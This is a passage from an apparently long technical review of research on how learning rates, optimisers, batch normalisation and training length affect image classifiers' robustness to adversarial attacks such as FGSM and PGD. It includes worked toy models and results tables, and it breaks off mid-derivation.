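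The proposition does not follow from these assumptions, because lowering the upper limit on input curvature need not lower the curvature itself. Suppose c is 1 at both rates. The curvature can then be at most 200 at η = 0.01 and 20 at η = 0.1. If the actual values were 10 and 15, both would be within their limits, but the higher rate would give more curvature. According to the proof, the gap between the limit and the actual value also shrinks as the rate rises, but that is true in this example too, where the gap falls from 190 to 5. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the result as a trend in expectation, and they exclude early training and adaptive optimisers. They checked the assumption about c on a three-layer MNIST network, where c rose with the learning rate.

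The experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. For each image, an attack searched for the small change that would shift the attribution map the most while barely affecting the predicted probabilities. The score is the distance between the maps before and after the attack, both scaled to length 1. A score of 0 means the map did not change, and 2 means it reversed.

| Network | Data | Learning rates compared | Shift at low rate | Shift at high rate |
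|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Imagenette | 0.005 and 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| ViT-B/16 | Imagenette | 0.001 and 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0.005 and 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| ViT-Tiny | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 and 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and the two ViTs are vision transformers. For the ResNet-50, the average shift corresponds to turning the map by about 36 degrees at the low rate and 6 degrees at the high one. Its clean accuracy also rose from 77% to 83%. An explicit penalty on the input gradient reduced the shift almost as much, to 0.11, but made training about four times slower.

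The comparison avoids two common problems. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at the same training loss for each rate, so the low-rate networks had fitted the data about as well as the high-rate ones. They also used no weight decay, so a higher rate did not bring the faster decay it normally does. They report that the ResNet-50's input gradients, which are closer to what matters for FGSM, shrank as the rate rose. But these were gradients of the log-probability, so they depend on the network's confidence.

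The shift varied greatly between images, with a standard deviation of 0.54 for the low-rate ResNet-50. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, two other kinds of attribution map became less stable at the higher rate, with one going from 0.06 to 0.13. For the ResNet-50, rates close to the point of divergence made the maps less stable again.

A single high learning rate made the ViTs' training unstable, so their last layer had a rate ten times lower than the rest of the network. Maps based on attention were an exception, becoming less stable at higher rates. A transformer cuts the image into patches, and its attention weights set how much each patch draws on the others. The softmax function makes the weights for each patch add up to 1. Higher learning rates concentrated the attention on fewer patches, which gave an attack more room to shift it. On Imagenette, the shift in one attention-based map rose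 from 0.12 to 0.35. Replacing softmax with an unnormalised alternative reversed the trend for that map. The gradient-based maps of the softmax transformers did become more stable, so the exception concerns the explanations more than the predictions.

A stable explanation does not make a prediction hard to change, either. The linear classifier described at the start has the same input gradient everywhere, so its attribution map never changes, but FGSM still flips its prediction on any image with a small enough margin.

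Low curvature can make FGSM more effective, because its single step works best when the gradient hardly changes along the way. PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so strong curvature weakens it less. If a higher learning rate makes a network smoother, the network's accuracy under FGSM should move closer to its accuracy under PGD, and a comparison that uses only FGSM could understate the benefit of the higher rate.

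### A model in which flatness makes no difference

In linear least squares, flatness in the weights and sensitivity to the pixels are unrelated. The model's output is w · x, and training minimises the average of ½(w · xᵢ − yᵢ)². The Hessian is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ, which depends on the images but not on the weights, so every solution has the same sharpness. The output's gradient with respect to the pixels is w, which can differ greatly between solutions.

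A linear model trained on a single two-pixel image, (1, 0), with a target of 1 has the loss ½(w₁ − 1)², where w₁ and w₂ are its weights on the two pixels. The sharpness is 1 for all weights, and any weights of the form (1, w₂) fit the image perfectly. For those weights, FGSM with ε = 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1 × (1 + |w₂|). The output falls from 1 to 0.9 if w₂ is 0, but to −1.1 if w₂ is 20, which flips the prediction.

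Gradient descent never changes w₂ in this model, because the second pixel of the training image is zero. Any learning rate below 2 leads to the same solution, so the rate has no effect on vulnerability to FGSM. Ma and Ying's inequality still holds, but here it reduces to ‖w‖ ≤ ‖w‖. The weight gradient is the image, and the sensitivity depends only on the norm of the first-layer weights, which flatness does not limit.

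Weight decay changes the result. With λ = 0.0005, no momentum and 78,200 updates (as in 200 epochs on CIFAR-10), w₂ shrinks from 20 to 0.4 at η = 0.1, but only to 19.2 at η = 0.001. FGSM then flips the prediction of the model trained at η = 0.001 but not the prediction of the model trained at η = 0.1. The higher learning rate protects the model here without finding a flatter minimum. Deep networks are not linear, but the training data can also leave some components of their weights barely constrained, so a learning-rate sweep with weight decay may produce the same effect.

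### Why cross-entropy weakens the argument

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for image classifiers, the sharpness can also be low because the network classifies its images confidently. With two classes, each image contributes p(1 − p) times the squared gradient of its margin with respect to the weights, where p is the probability of the wrong class. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.0066 at a margin of 5 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10, so a confidently classified image adds almost nothing to the sharpness, however strongly its scores respond to the weights.

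At η = 0.1, the plain limit of 20 on the sharpness allows squared weight gradients of at least 3,000 if every image has a margin of 5, and at least 440,000 if every margin is 10. The weight gradient can therefore be 11 times the margin in the first case and 66 times in the second. As the network becomes more confident, the limit becomes less informative about how easily an attack could overcome the margin.

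Mehrpanah and colleagues expect their argument to apply to cross-entropy because the same factor appears in the input curvature. That is reasonable for the curvature of the loss, but FGSM succeeds by closing the gap between the scores, which does not contain the factor. This is also why small loss gradients did not indicate which of Yao and colleagues' networks were more robust. A better test would train networks at several learning rates to the same cross-entropy loss and compare the input gradient of the score gap, divided by the margin, on the same test images.

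### Which images benefit

Kwag and colleagues tested whether staying at the edge of stability makes a network more robust. They trained small fully connected networks on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, using full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01. When the sharpness first reached the limit of 200, they split each run into two branches. One continued at 0.01 while the other dropped to 0.005, which raised its limit to 400 and moved it away from the edge for a while.

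The higher rate sped up learning on some training images and slowed it on others. At the edge, the loss fell fastest on images whose weight gradients lined up with the steepest direction of the loss. In the main experiment, which used cars and trucks, these were mostly artificial outliers made by pushing ordinary images away from the other class. The loss on typical images and on images near the boundary between the classes fell faster after the rate was halved.

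The effect on robustness also depended on how extreme the outliers in the training data were. Kwag and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.03 on 50 test images near the class boundary. When the training set contained moderate outliers, images near the boundary dominated the steepest direction, and the branch with the higher learning rate was more robust. When the outliers were more extreme, they dominated the steepest direction, and the branch with the lower rate was more robust.

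These robustness results come from a single run, and with only 50 images the standard error can be as large as seven percentage points. If the results replicate, the benefit of low sharpness will depend on which images cause the steepest curvature, so keeping sharpness low will not be enough to protect a network.

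## Does the optimiser's step size change which image features the network uses?

A network can fit its training images using different patterns, and FGSM can disrupt some of them far more easily than others. Suppose cat images are 0.3 brighter in the middle than ship images, and every cat image also has a faint checkerboard, with alternate pixels lighter and darker by 0.01, while every ship image has the opposite checkerboard. Either pattern is enough to tell the classes apart. An FGSM perturbation with ε = 8/255, or about 0.03, is more than enough to reverse the checkerboard, but it can remove only about a tenth of the brightness difference.

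If a larger learning rate made a network rely less on faint patterns, it could protect the network against FGSM even without finding a flatter minimum. The learning rate changes which patterns networks use, but the best experiments on this tested patterns that are easy to see.

### Shortcuts in the training data

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied patterns that correlate with the label in the training images but not in the test images. In Colored MNIST, for example, each digit has its own colour in 97.5% of the training images. In the test images, colour is unrelated to the digit, so a network that has learned colour instead of shape does badly.

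Each network was trained with SGD at a constant learning rate, without weight decay, until it classified every training image correctly, so undertraining is unlikely to explain the results. Accuracy on the test images generally rose with the learning rate. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy for ResNet-18s across the rates tried.

| Dataset | True feature | Shortcut | Learning rates | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
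|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digit shape | Digit colour | 0.001 to 0.25 | 68% | 92% |
| Double MNIST | Left digit | Brighter right digit | 0.001 to 0.1 | 85% | 96% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | CIFAR-10 object | MNIST digit beside it | 0.001 to 0.25 | 26% | 48% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object | Type of image corruption | 0.001 to 0.5 | 35% | 48% |

The effect depended on the network. A ResNet-50's accuracy on Double MNIST ranged from 42% to 96% across learning rates, but a fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR stayed at 35% over a narrower range of rates. The trend appeared with Adam as well as plain SGD, and with a pretrained transformer that Barsbey and colleagues trained on photographs of faces using AdamW. On Colored MNIST, smaller batches and more momentum helped about as much as a larger learning rate, with best accuracies of 90% and 91%.

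### Confident mistakes

The proposed explanation starts from the tendency of networks to learn a simple pattern, such as colour, before a complicated one, such as shape. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves this for a simplified model in which the simple pattern is common and strong enough. Early in training, the network therefore classifies by colour, so it gets an image right when its colour is typical of its class and wrong otherwise.

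A large learning rate also makes the output scores grow quickly, so the network makes those mistakes with higher confidence. If 25 of 1,000 training images from two classes are atypical, and m is the gap between the two scores, the loss is ln(1 + eᵐ) on each atypical image and ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) on each typical one. Raising m from 1 to 5 increases the atypical images' share of the total loss from 10% to 95%. Updates follow the gradient rather than the loss itself, but the atypical images' share of the gradient with respect to the scores also rises, from 7% to 79%.

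At that point, most of each update corrects mistakes on atypical images, which discourages the network from using colour. Barsbey and colleagues argue that this effect is weaker with a small learning rate, so the network can keep using colour and memorise the exceptions. In their ResNet-18s, test accuracy correlated very strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from atypical images during training. However, their proof covers only what happens as the scores grow. It does not derive that growth from the learning rate, and the correlation across rates could have another cause.

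Barsbey and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary CIFAR-10, with no planted shortcut. Networks trained at high learning rates relied less on the background and more on the outlines of objects. The example pictures exaggerate the contrast, because the researchers chose images that most high-rate networks classified correctly and most low-rate networks misclassified. But they also measured the share of attribution that fell on the background, which was lower at high rates.

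### Why this is not a test of FGSM

Barsbey and colleagues did not run FGSM or any other adversarial attack. Their experiments replace one visible feature with another, whereas FGSM changes every pixel slightly, so a network could do well on one test and badly on the other.

Relying on a shortcut can make a network less vulnerable to FGSM. For example, a classifier for red and green digits could subtract the average green value of the digit's pixels from the average red value. For a pure red digit the difference is 1, and FGSM at ε = 8/255 can lower it by at most about 0.06. FGSM therefore hardly affects this classifier, even though it fails completely once colour stops matching the label. A network that has learned the shapes of thin strokes may have a much smaller margin relative to the change FGSM can make.

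Because the scores grow so quickly at high rates, an FGSM test of these networks should use the score gap instead of the loss.

### SGD, Adam and RMSProp

Faint image patterns matter more in research on optimisers. RMSProp divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, and Adam does the same and adds momentum. A weight with a tiny gradient can therefore move about as far as one with a large gradient, so training can build up weights on patterns that barely affect the loss.

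In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) compared the three optimisers on seven image datasets. They trained for 200 epochs without weight decay and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. For each optimiser, they tried many starting rates and kept the one with the best clean validation accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results below are averages over three ResNet-18s without batch normalisation.

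| | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 0.2 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Clean accuracy | 90.2% | 90.7% | 90.5% |
| Random noise, variance 0.007 | 68.7% | 58.5% | 61.5% |
| Attack with straight-line distance up to 0.2 | 37.6% | 29.6% | 25.5% |
| Attack with ε = 1/255 | 53.9% | 50.6% | 47.9% |
| Attack with ε = 2/255 | 21.3% | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| Attack with ε = 4/255 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

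Ma and colleagues used Croce and Hein's attacks, not FGSM. The attacks in the last three rows are the most similar to FGSM because they also limit the change to each pixel. SGD also kept the highest accuracy under attack in nearly every comparison on the other datasets. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it kept 31.5% accuracy, compared with 8.8% for Adam and 7.3% for RMSProp. With batch normalisation, SGD's lead on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255 grew to 11 points, although its clean accuracy was then about one point lower.

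Adam and RMSProp rescale the gradient before multiplying it by the learning rate, so the starting rates in the table don't show that large steps protect a network.

Comparing SGD with and without a momentum of 0.9, with nothing else changed, gives a better guide to the effect of step length. Adding this momentum can make the steps up to ten times as long. Longer steps had no consistent effect on robust accuracy. At ε = 1/255, it rose from 53.9% to 55.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.2% to 56.4% on Imagenette, but fell from 80.7% to 77.3% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

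### Irrelevant frequencies

To explain SGD's advantage, Ma and colleagues split images into wave patterns. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies describe fine detail. Accuracy on the original test images hardly changed when they removed more than half of the patterns from the training images, either those with the highest frequencies or the weakest ones. They call frequencies that can be removed this way irrelevant. The training loss barely depends on these frequencies, so it does little to control how the network responds to them.

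They then added random noise to the test images in one frequency band at a time. Noise in the lowest band hurt all the networks about equally. In higher bands, it did little damage to networks trained with SGD but much more to those trained with Adam or RMSProp, especially on CIFAR-100. This links the robustness gap to fine patterns, though random noise is a much weaker test than an attack.

A linear model shows how the optimiser could cause this. The version here simplifies the numbers in Ma and colleagues' example. It needs three pixels and two useful patterns, because with only one useful pattern the effect disappears. Every training image has the form

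(p + q, p, p − q)

where p sets the overall brightness and q the slope from left to right. Both vary independently, with mean 0 and variance 1. The middle pixel is always the average of its neighbours, so the zigzag pattern (1, −2, 1) never occurs. It is the irrelevant frequency.

The target output is 3p + 6q. A linear model with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ gives

(w₁ + w₂ + w₃)p + (w₁ − w₃)q

so it fits every image if its weights add up to 3 and w₁ − w₃ is 6. Many sets of weights do this.

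If all three weights start at zero, the average gradient of the squared loss is (−9, −3, 3). Gradient descent moves the weights by −η times the gradient, and the zigzag part of that movement is proportional to 9 − 2 × 3 − 3 = 0. The zigzag part is also zero at every later step, so the weights never develop one. They converge to (4, 1, −2).

Sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam and RMSProp, updates the weights using only the signs of the gradient, just as FGSM does with pixels. Here each step moves the weights by η × (1, 1, −1), which contains some zigzag. The signs stay the same until the model fits the data, at weights of (3, 3, −3).

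The two models give the same output for any image without a zigzag, but FGSM can add a zigzag to the image. It can lower the first model's output by ε × (4 + 1 + 2) = 7ε and the second's by ε × (3 + 3 + 3) = 9ε. Suppose both models output 0.8 for an image, and outputs above zero mean the positive class. An attack with ε = 0.1 can lower the first model's output to 0.1 and the second's to −0.1, so only the second changes its prediction.

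The learning rate makes almost no difference to this result, so in this model robustness depends on the choice of optimiser but not on the step size. Sign descent takes 30 steps to reach (3, 3, −3) at η = 0.1 and 300 steps at η = 0.01. Each step at the lower rate adds a tenth as much zigzag, but there are ten times as many steps. Gradient descent's final weights are also the same at any stable rate. Ma and colleagues likewise found that the drift in their own model does not depend on the rate, apart from a final wobble about the size of η.

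The advantage of gradient descent depends partly on starting with all weights at zero. If the starting weights already contain some zigzag, gradient descent leaves it there, while sign descent may add to it or cancel part of it. Gradient descent also does not find the weights that best resist FGSM, which are (4.5, 0, −1.5) and limit the damage to 6ε.

Evidence from deep networks supports the linear account only indirectly. Ma and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how strongly each network's output could respond to changes in its input, and SGD had the lowest limit on all seven datasets. On CIFAR-10, the limit was 26.8 for SGD, 28.7 for Adam and 37.8 for RMSProp. But Adam and RMSProp had almost the same accuracy at ε = 2/255, so the limit is a poor measure of the size of differences in robustness, and it doesn't take the margins into account.

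### Results that disagree

The earlier paper *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Khoury, 2020) describes a linear problem in which adaptive methods produce much less robust models than SGD. One feature gives the label, two are always 1, and the rest each appear in only one training example. If the weights start at zero, any adaptive method gives weights of equal size to all the features that occur in the training data. With 100 training examples per class, an attack can then flip a correct prediction by changing each feature by 0.005. For a model trained with SGD, the change has to be about 0.25.

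The learning rate does not appear in either solution. The adaptive solution also assigns every new example to the same class, so it fails even without an attack. That makes the problem a poor model of image classifiers, which usually have similar clean accuracy whichever optimiser trained them.

Khoury's experiments with real networks gave mixed results. For each optimiser, Khoury searched for the learning rate that gave the most robust network on validation images. Khoury attacked the networks with PGD and BoundaryAttack++, which does not use gradients. The scores below, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), are robust accuracies after standard training, averaged over a range of attack sizes.

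| Optimiser | MNIST, change per pixel | MNIST, straight-line distance | CIFAR-10, change per pixel | CIFAR-10, straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Adam | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| RMSProp | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Adagrad | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

When the attack limited the change to each pixel, as FGSM does, RMSProp gave the most robust network on MNIST and plain SGD gave the least robust on CIFAR-10. On MNIST at ε = 0.2, the RMSProp network kept 22% accuracy and the Adam network 7%. Each score comes from a single final network, so the small gaps on CIFAR-10 may be chance. RMSProp's lead on MNIST is less likely to be chance, and it contradicts Ma and colleagues' result.

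The two studies may conflict partly because they chose learning rates differently. Ma and colleagues picked the rate with the best clean accuracy, while Khoury picked the one with the best robustness. If robustness varies with the rate within each optimiser, choosing by clean accuracy could put Adam and RMSProp at a disadvantage that choosing by robustness removes. The networks and attacks also differed, so this is a guess. Testing it would require the robust accuracy of every network in the sweep, not only the chosen ones.

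In adversarial training, SGD more consistently outperforms Adam and its relatives. Khoury's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 45% accuracy at ε = 8/255 with SGD and momentum, against 34% with RMSProp. In *Generalist++* (2025), replacing SGD with Adam for the adversarial part of training also noticeably lowered robustness. But Muon did better than SGD in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), where accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.7% with Muon, 44.1% with SGD and 42.5% with AdamW. Muon evens out the size of each update across the directions of a weight matrix, so it resembles sign descent more than it resembles SGD. Its higher accuracy shows that rescaling the updates does not always make a network easier to fool.

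### Networks whose weights barely move

In lazy training, a network fits its training data while its weights stay very close to their random starting values. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang et al., 2022) proves that a single gradient step can fool networks trained this way. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of m units, and images of d pixels scaled to a length of 1.

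The starting weights make the classifier vulnerable to small changes in the image. Take a linear function with d random weights, each of typical size 1. Its output for an image of length 1 is also about 1, because most of the terms cancel. Its input gradient is the list of weights, which has a length of about √d. For an MNIST image, d is 784, so the gradient's length is about 28. Moving the image against the gradient by 1/28, or 3.6% of the image's length, lowers the output by about 1, which is enough to change its sign.

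Lazy training does not fix this because it hardly changes the weights. Wang and colleagues' definition lets each hidden unit's weight vector move by at most C/√m, where C is a constant and m is the number of hidden units. With C = 10 and 100,000 units, that is 0.03, compared with a starting length of about 28. Such small movements across many units can together change the output enough to fit the labels, but they leave the large random gradient in place. The gradient also stays almost constant over the short distance the attack moves the input, so one step is enough. This attack follows the gradient itself, while FGSM uses only its signs, but both exploit the same weakness.

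The theorem requires the network's width m to be at least d²·⁴ and at most a constant times exp(d⁰·²⁴). If that constant is 1, no width meets both conditions until d reaches about three million, so the experiments are more relevant to ordinary images. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 units to tell the MNIST digits 0 and 1 apart, and stopped training if any unit's weights moved too far. Test error was below 1%, but the change needed to flip a prediction shrank in proportion to 1/√d, as the theory predicts. Flipping a prediction took a larger change in networks whose weights were allowed to move further.

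A small learning rate does not make training lazy. Wang and colleagues attribute lazy training to the way the network scales its output, and their networks stayed lazy at a rate of 0.1. A smaller rate shortens each step, but the weights still have to move far enough to fit the data. In the three-pixel model, gradient descent moved the weights from zero to (4, 1, −2) whatever the rate. If a deep network trained at a small rate stays near its starting point, training may just have stopped too early.

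The learning rate can still affect whether a network stays in the lazy regime. In very wide networks, theory predicts lazy behaviour at small rates, but a rate above the initial stability limit can push the weights out of that regime. In ordinary networks, the learning rate can have a similar effect through weight decay, which removes much less of the starting weights at a low rate. A network trained at a low rate could therefore keep some of its initial random sensitivity, even after it has fitted its training images.

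## Does it matter when the rate is lowered and how long training lasts?

After the same number of epochs, a network trained at a learning rate of 0.001 is usually at an earlier stage of training than one trained at 0.1, so some of the apparent effect of the learning rate may be an effect of training time. Vulnerability does change over the course of training. Some networks became harder to fool long after their clean accuracy had levelled off, and lowering the rate can change a network within a few epochs.

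### Rate times steps

If the gradient hardly changes between updates, ten updates at a learning rate of 0.01 move the weights about as far as one update at 0.1. The learning rate times the number of updates then roughly measures how far the weights move during training. By this measure, 10,000 updates at 0.1 are equivalent to a million at 0.001. With batches of 128 on CIFAR-10, the first takes about 26 epochs and the second about 2,560.

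Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, checked the rule on a small fully connected network, using all 5,000 training images in every update. When they plotted sharpness against rate times steps, the curves for different rates coincided until each run reached its 2/η limit. Up to that point, the runs followed the same path at different speeds. *Edge Flow* (2026) shows the same pattern for the training loss, and runs with larger rates left the shared path sooner. The rule did not hold for a transformer or a deep linear network, even below the limit.

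Above the limit, the same product of learning rate and number of updates yields less progress, because part of each step goes into bouncing back and forth. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with very small steps, it reached 99% training accuracy at a product of 14.9. At a learning rate of 0.16, it took 329 updates, a product of 52.6.

When the rate falls during training, we have to add up the rates of all the updates. According to *Predicting Training Time Without Training* (2020), momentum multiplies this total by 1/(1 − μ), or ten at the usual μ of 0.9. Zimmer and Karame's longest runs, 200 epochs on a cosine schedule, would therefore total about 39,000 at a starting rate of 0.1 but only 39 at 0.0001. If a ResNet-18 needs about as large a total as that VGG to fit its training images, their lowest-rate network had at best trained a little past that point.

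One remedy is to train longer at low rates. *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* (2019) did this below a reference rate, increasing the number of updates in inverse proportion to the rate. This matches the distance, meaning the sum of the learning rates over all updates. It also matches the total effect of weight decay, which depends on λ times that sum. It does not match the gradient noise, which builds up in proportion to η/B over a given distance. If FGSM accuracy still differed after this matching, that would be good evidence that the learning rate does more than set the speed of training.

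### Robustness that arrives late

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, kept training networks long after their clean accuracy had levelled off. One was a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10 using Adam and no weight decay. It began to resist PGD after about 10,000 updates, and by 200,000 (which would be about 510 epochs with batches of 128) its accuracy under attack was almost as high as its clean accuracy. They call this effect delayed robustness and also found it in smaller networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

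The result is hard to trust because the attacks used large values of ε, from 0.03 to 0.20. Even 0.03 is close to 8/255, where Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept only 45.8% accuracy under PGD. Long training without weight decay is also the setting in which output scores grow until the loss gradient vanishes, so PGD may have failed on many images that a better attack would have made the network misclassify. PGD took ten steps of 0.0156, so it could change each pixel by at most 0.156 from its starting point. Unless that starting point was random, the attack could not reach the limits set by the two largest values of ε.

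Humayun and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on a network whose test accuracy rose long after it had fitted its training images. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose as well, so vanished gradients probably don't explain the whole effect.

Their explanation concerns the creases of a piecewise linear network, the places where a ReLU unit switches on or off. They call the number of creases near an image its local complexity. To measure it, they take 25 random perpendicular directions from the image and step 0.005 both ways along each one. They pass the resulting 50 points through the network and count the units that are on for some points and off for others. For example, a unit that switches on when a certain pixel passes 0.5 could count for an image where that pixel is 0.501, but not for one where it is 0.52.

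Local complexity usually fell at the start of training, rose while the network fitted its training images, and then fell again. During the second fall, the creases moved away from the images and gathered near the boundaries between classes, so each image ended up in a larger region where the network is linear. Humayun and colleagues call this region migration, and the networks became more robust as it happened.

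Larger linear regions do not protect a network unless its scores also change slowly relative to the margin. The linear classifier described at the start has no creases, yet FGSM is the best possible attack on it. In Humayun and colleagues' pictures of an MNIST network, the slope was steepest near the class boundary, so the scores may have been fairly flat around the images. But flattening the scores around an image does not necessarily move the boundary. If the nearest misclassified image is still only 0.02 away, the network is as easy to fool as before, although the gradient gives an attack less information about which direction to take.

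### Why batch normalisation prevents it

Batch normalisation keeps the creases close to the images. Suppose a unit switches on when its weighted input is above zero, and three images give it inputs of 9, 10 and 11, all well inside the region where it is on. Batch normalisation subtracts the average, which leaves −1, 0 and 1, so the crease now runs through the middle of the images. This shift puts the crease where its mean squared distance from the images is smallest. The network can learn an offset that moves the crease away, but each layer starts with its creases among the data.

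When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to their ResNet-18 and to a smaller convolutional network, delayed robustness either did not appear or appeared much later. Most ResNets use batch normalisation, so delayed robustness probably has little effect on ordinary learning-rate sweeps.

Batch normalisation also lowers robustness when training lasts the usual length of time. *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (Benz, Zhang and Kweon, 2020) reports that batch normalisation raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 96% but cut its accuracy under PGD at ε = 1/255 from 49% to 36%.

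Humayun and colleagues varied the batch size, width, depth, weight decay and amount of data, but not the learning rate. Raising the batch size from 64 to 512 made the ResNet-18 robust sooner, which they attribute to less gradient noise. Yao and colleagues found the opposite effect, with large batches lowering FGSM accuracy. At the larger batch size, the network also trains on eight times as many images in the same number of updates, so noise may not be the reason it became robust sooner.

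A smaller learning rate would also reduce the noise, but it would slow training. If the point at which a network becomes robust depends on the learning rate times the number of updates, a network that became robust after 10,000 updates would need 100,000 at a tenth of the rate. In a sweep with a fixed number of updates, the low-rate networks might then look vulnerable only because training ended before they became robust.

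### A few very large activations

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) links region migration to a few very large activations (outputs of individual units in the network). In the paper's ResNet-18, the largest reached about 15,000, far above the rest. Such activations appeared late in training, as local complexity fell and accuracy under attack rose.

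A large activation can push an image's internal representation away from the creases of the next layer. For example, a unit with weights of 1 and 1 and inputs of 0.5 and −0.4 has a weighted input of 0.1, so its distance to its crease is 0.1/√2, or about 0.07. Adding a third input of 100 with a weight of 0.5 raises the weighted input to 50.1 and the distance to 50.1/1.5, or about 33, so a small change to the image can no longer switch the unit off.

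Fahradyan and colleagues prove that a large enough activation has this effect throughout a fully connected network with shortcut connections. They assume that every unit gives the large activation enough weight, and their proof does not cover attention or normalisation layers.

One experiment tested whether the large activations cause the effect by setting the four largest to zero in ViT Tiny, a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, and comparing the result with zeroing four random activations. In the table, consistency is the share of predictions that the attack left unchanged, whether or not they were right.

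| Activations set to zero | Clean accuracy | Consistency under attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| Four largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| Four at random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |

The drop from 39.84% to 21.88% is probably too large to be chance. The figures in the first two rows are all multiples of 1/128, so the test may have used as few as 128 images, but even then the drop would be about three standard errors. A more serious problem is that zeroing the largest activations also lowered clean accuracy by 12.5 points. A damaged network may have smaller margins, which would make its predictions easier to change regardless of any effect on the creases. Zeroing random activations does almost no damage, so it can't rule this out. A better control would damage the network equally in some other way.

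Fahradyan and colleagues used AutoAttack, a stronger test than PGD alone, and still found that robustness rose late in training. But for the ResNet-18 and the vision transformers, they set ε to 0.0025, a twelfth of the smallest value in the 2024 experiments. For comparison, the smallest change that fooled the standard CIFAR-10 network in the FAB paper averaged 0.006. The results support a late gain against very small changes, but they do not confirm robustness at 8/255.

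The vision transformers kept layer normalisation and still showed the effect. This fits the explanation for batch normalisation, because layer normalisation rescales each image's signals separately and does not centre a unit's crease on the training set. Training again used Adam with a fixed learning rate, 0.001 for the ResNet-18 and 0.0003 for the vision transformers.

### Training of ordinary length

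Over more typical training times, networks may become less smooth. Benz and colleagues compared a ResNet-18's input gradient on each CIFAR-10 image with its gradient after a small random change to the image. The two became less similar as standard training continued, so the direction FGSM follows became less stable.

A starting learning rate of 0.5 gave more similar gradients than lower rates early in training, but less similar ones by the end. Its clean accuracy was lower at first and higher by the end. The differences were small, and Benz and colleagues concluded that most of the settings they tried had no significant influence. Still, which learning rate appears to produce the smoother network could depend on the epoch at which the networks are compared.

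### After the rate drops

Lowering the learning rate during training changes how well a network works as a surrogate in a transfer attack. *Going Further* trained ResNet-50 surrogates on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and was divided by ten at epochs 50 and 100. The attack took 50 FGSM steps within ε = 4/255, on images that all ten target networks classified correctly. For every target, the best surrogate came from epochs 51 to 55, just after the first cut. Surrogates whose training stopped around then fooled the targets 70% of the time on average, compared with 56% for fully trained ones.

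In a second experiment, the learning rate dropped only once in each run, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer peaked soon after the drop every time, though less strongly when the drop came at epoch 25, while the network was still in its initial phase of fast learning. When the rate stayed at 0.1, transfer levelled off without peaking.

This is hard to explain by distance travelled. On the standard schedule, the first 50 epochs account for 90% of the sum of the rates and the last 50 for less than 1%, yet transfer rose and fell markedly after the first drop. The fall in the rate itself seems to matter. (In adversarial training, stopping soon after the first drop matters too, as *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found.)

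Benz and colleagues proposed that networks first learn robust features, which small changes to the image do not disrupt, and then more fragile ones that transfer less well. *Going Further* tested this with surrogates trained on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mainly robust features and the other mainly fragile ones. If the proposal were right, surrogates trained on the fragile version should have kept improving as they learned more fragile features. Both kinds peaked after the learning rate drops and then declined, which counts against the proposal.

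### Why sharpness falls at the drop

*Going Further* also tracked the sharpness of the surrogates and the sum of all the Hessian's eigenvalues. Each fell abruptly at both learning rate drops, just as transfer peaked, and then slowly rose.

This seems to contradict the 2/η limit. With momentum, cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit from 38 to 380, so the sharpness can grow further. When Cohen and colleagues cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in full-batch training, the sharpness began to rise immediately and stopped only near the new limit of 300.

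But a higher limit allows more sharpness without requiring it, and mini-batch training often stays well below the limit. Lowering the rate also reduces the effect of gradient noise, which full-batch training does not have. In the one-weight model with loss ½hw², noise of variance σ²/B keeps the weight jittering around the minimum. When ηh is small, this adds to the average loss about

ησ²/(4B)

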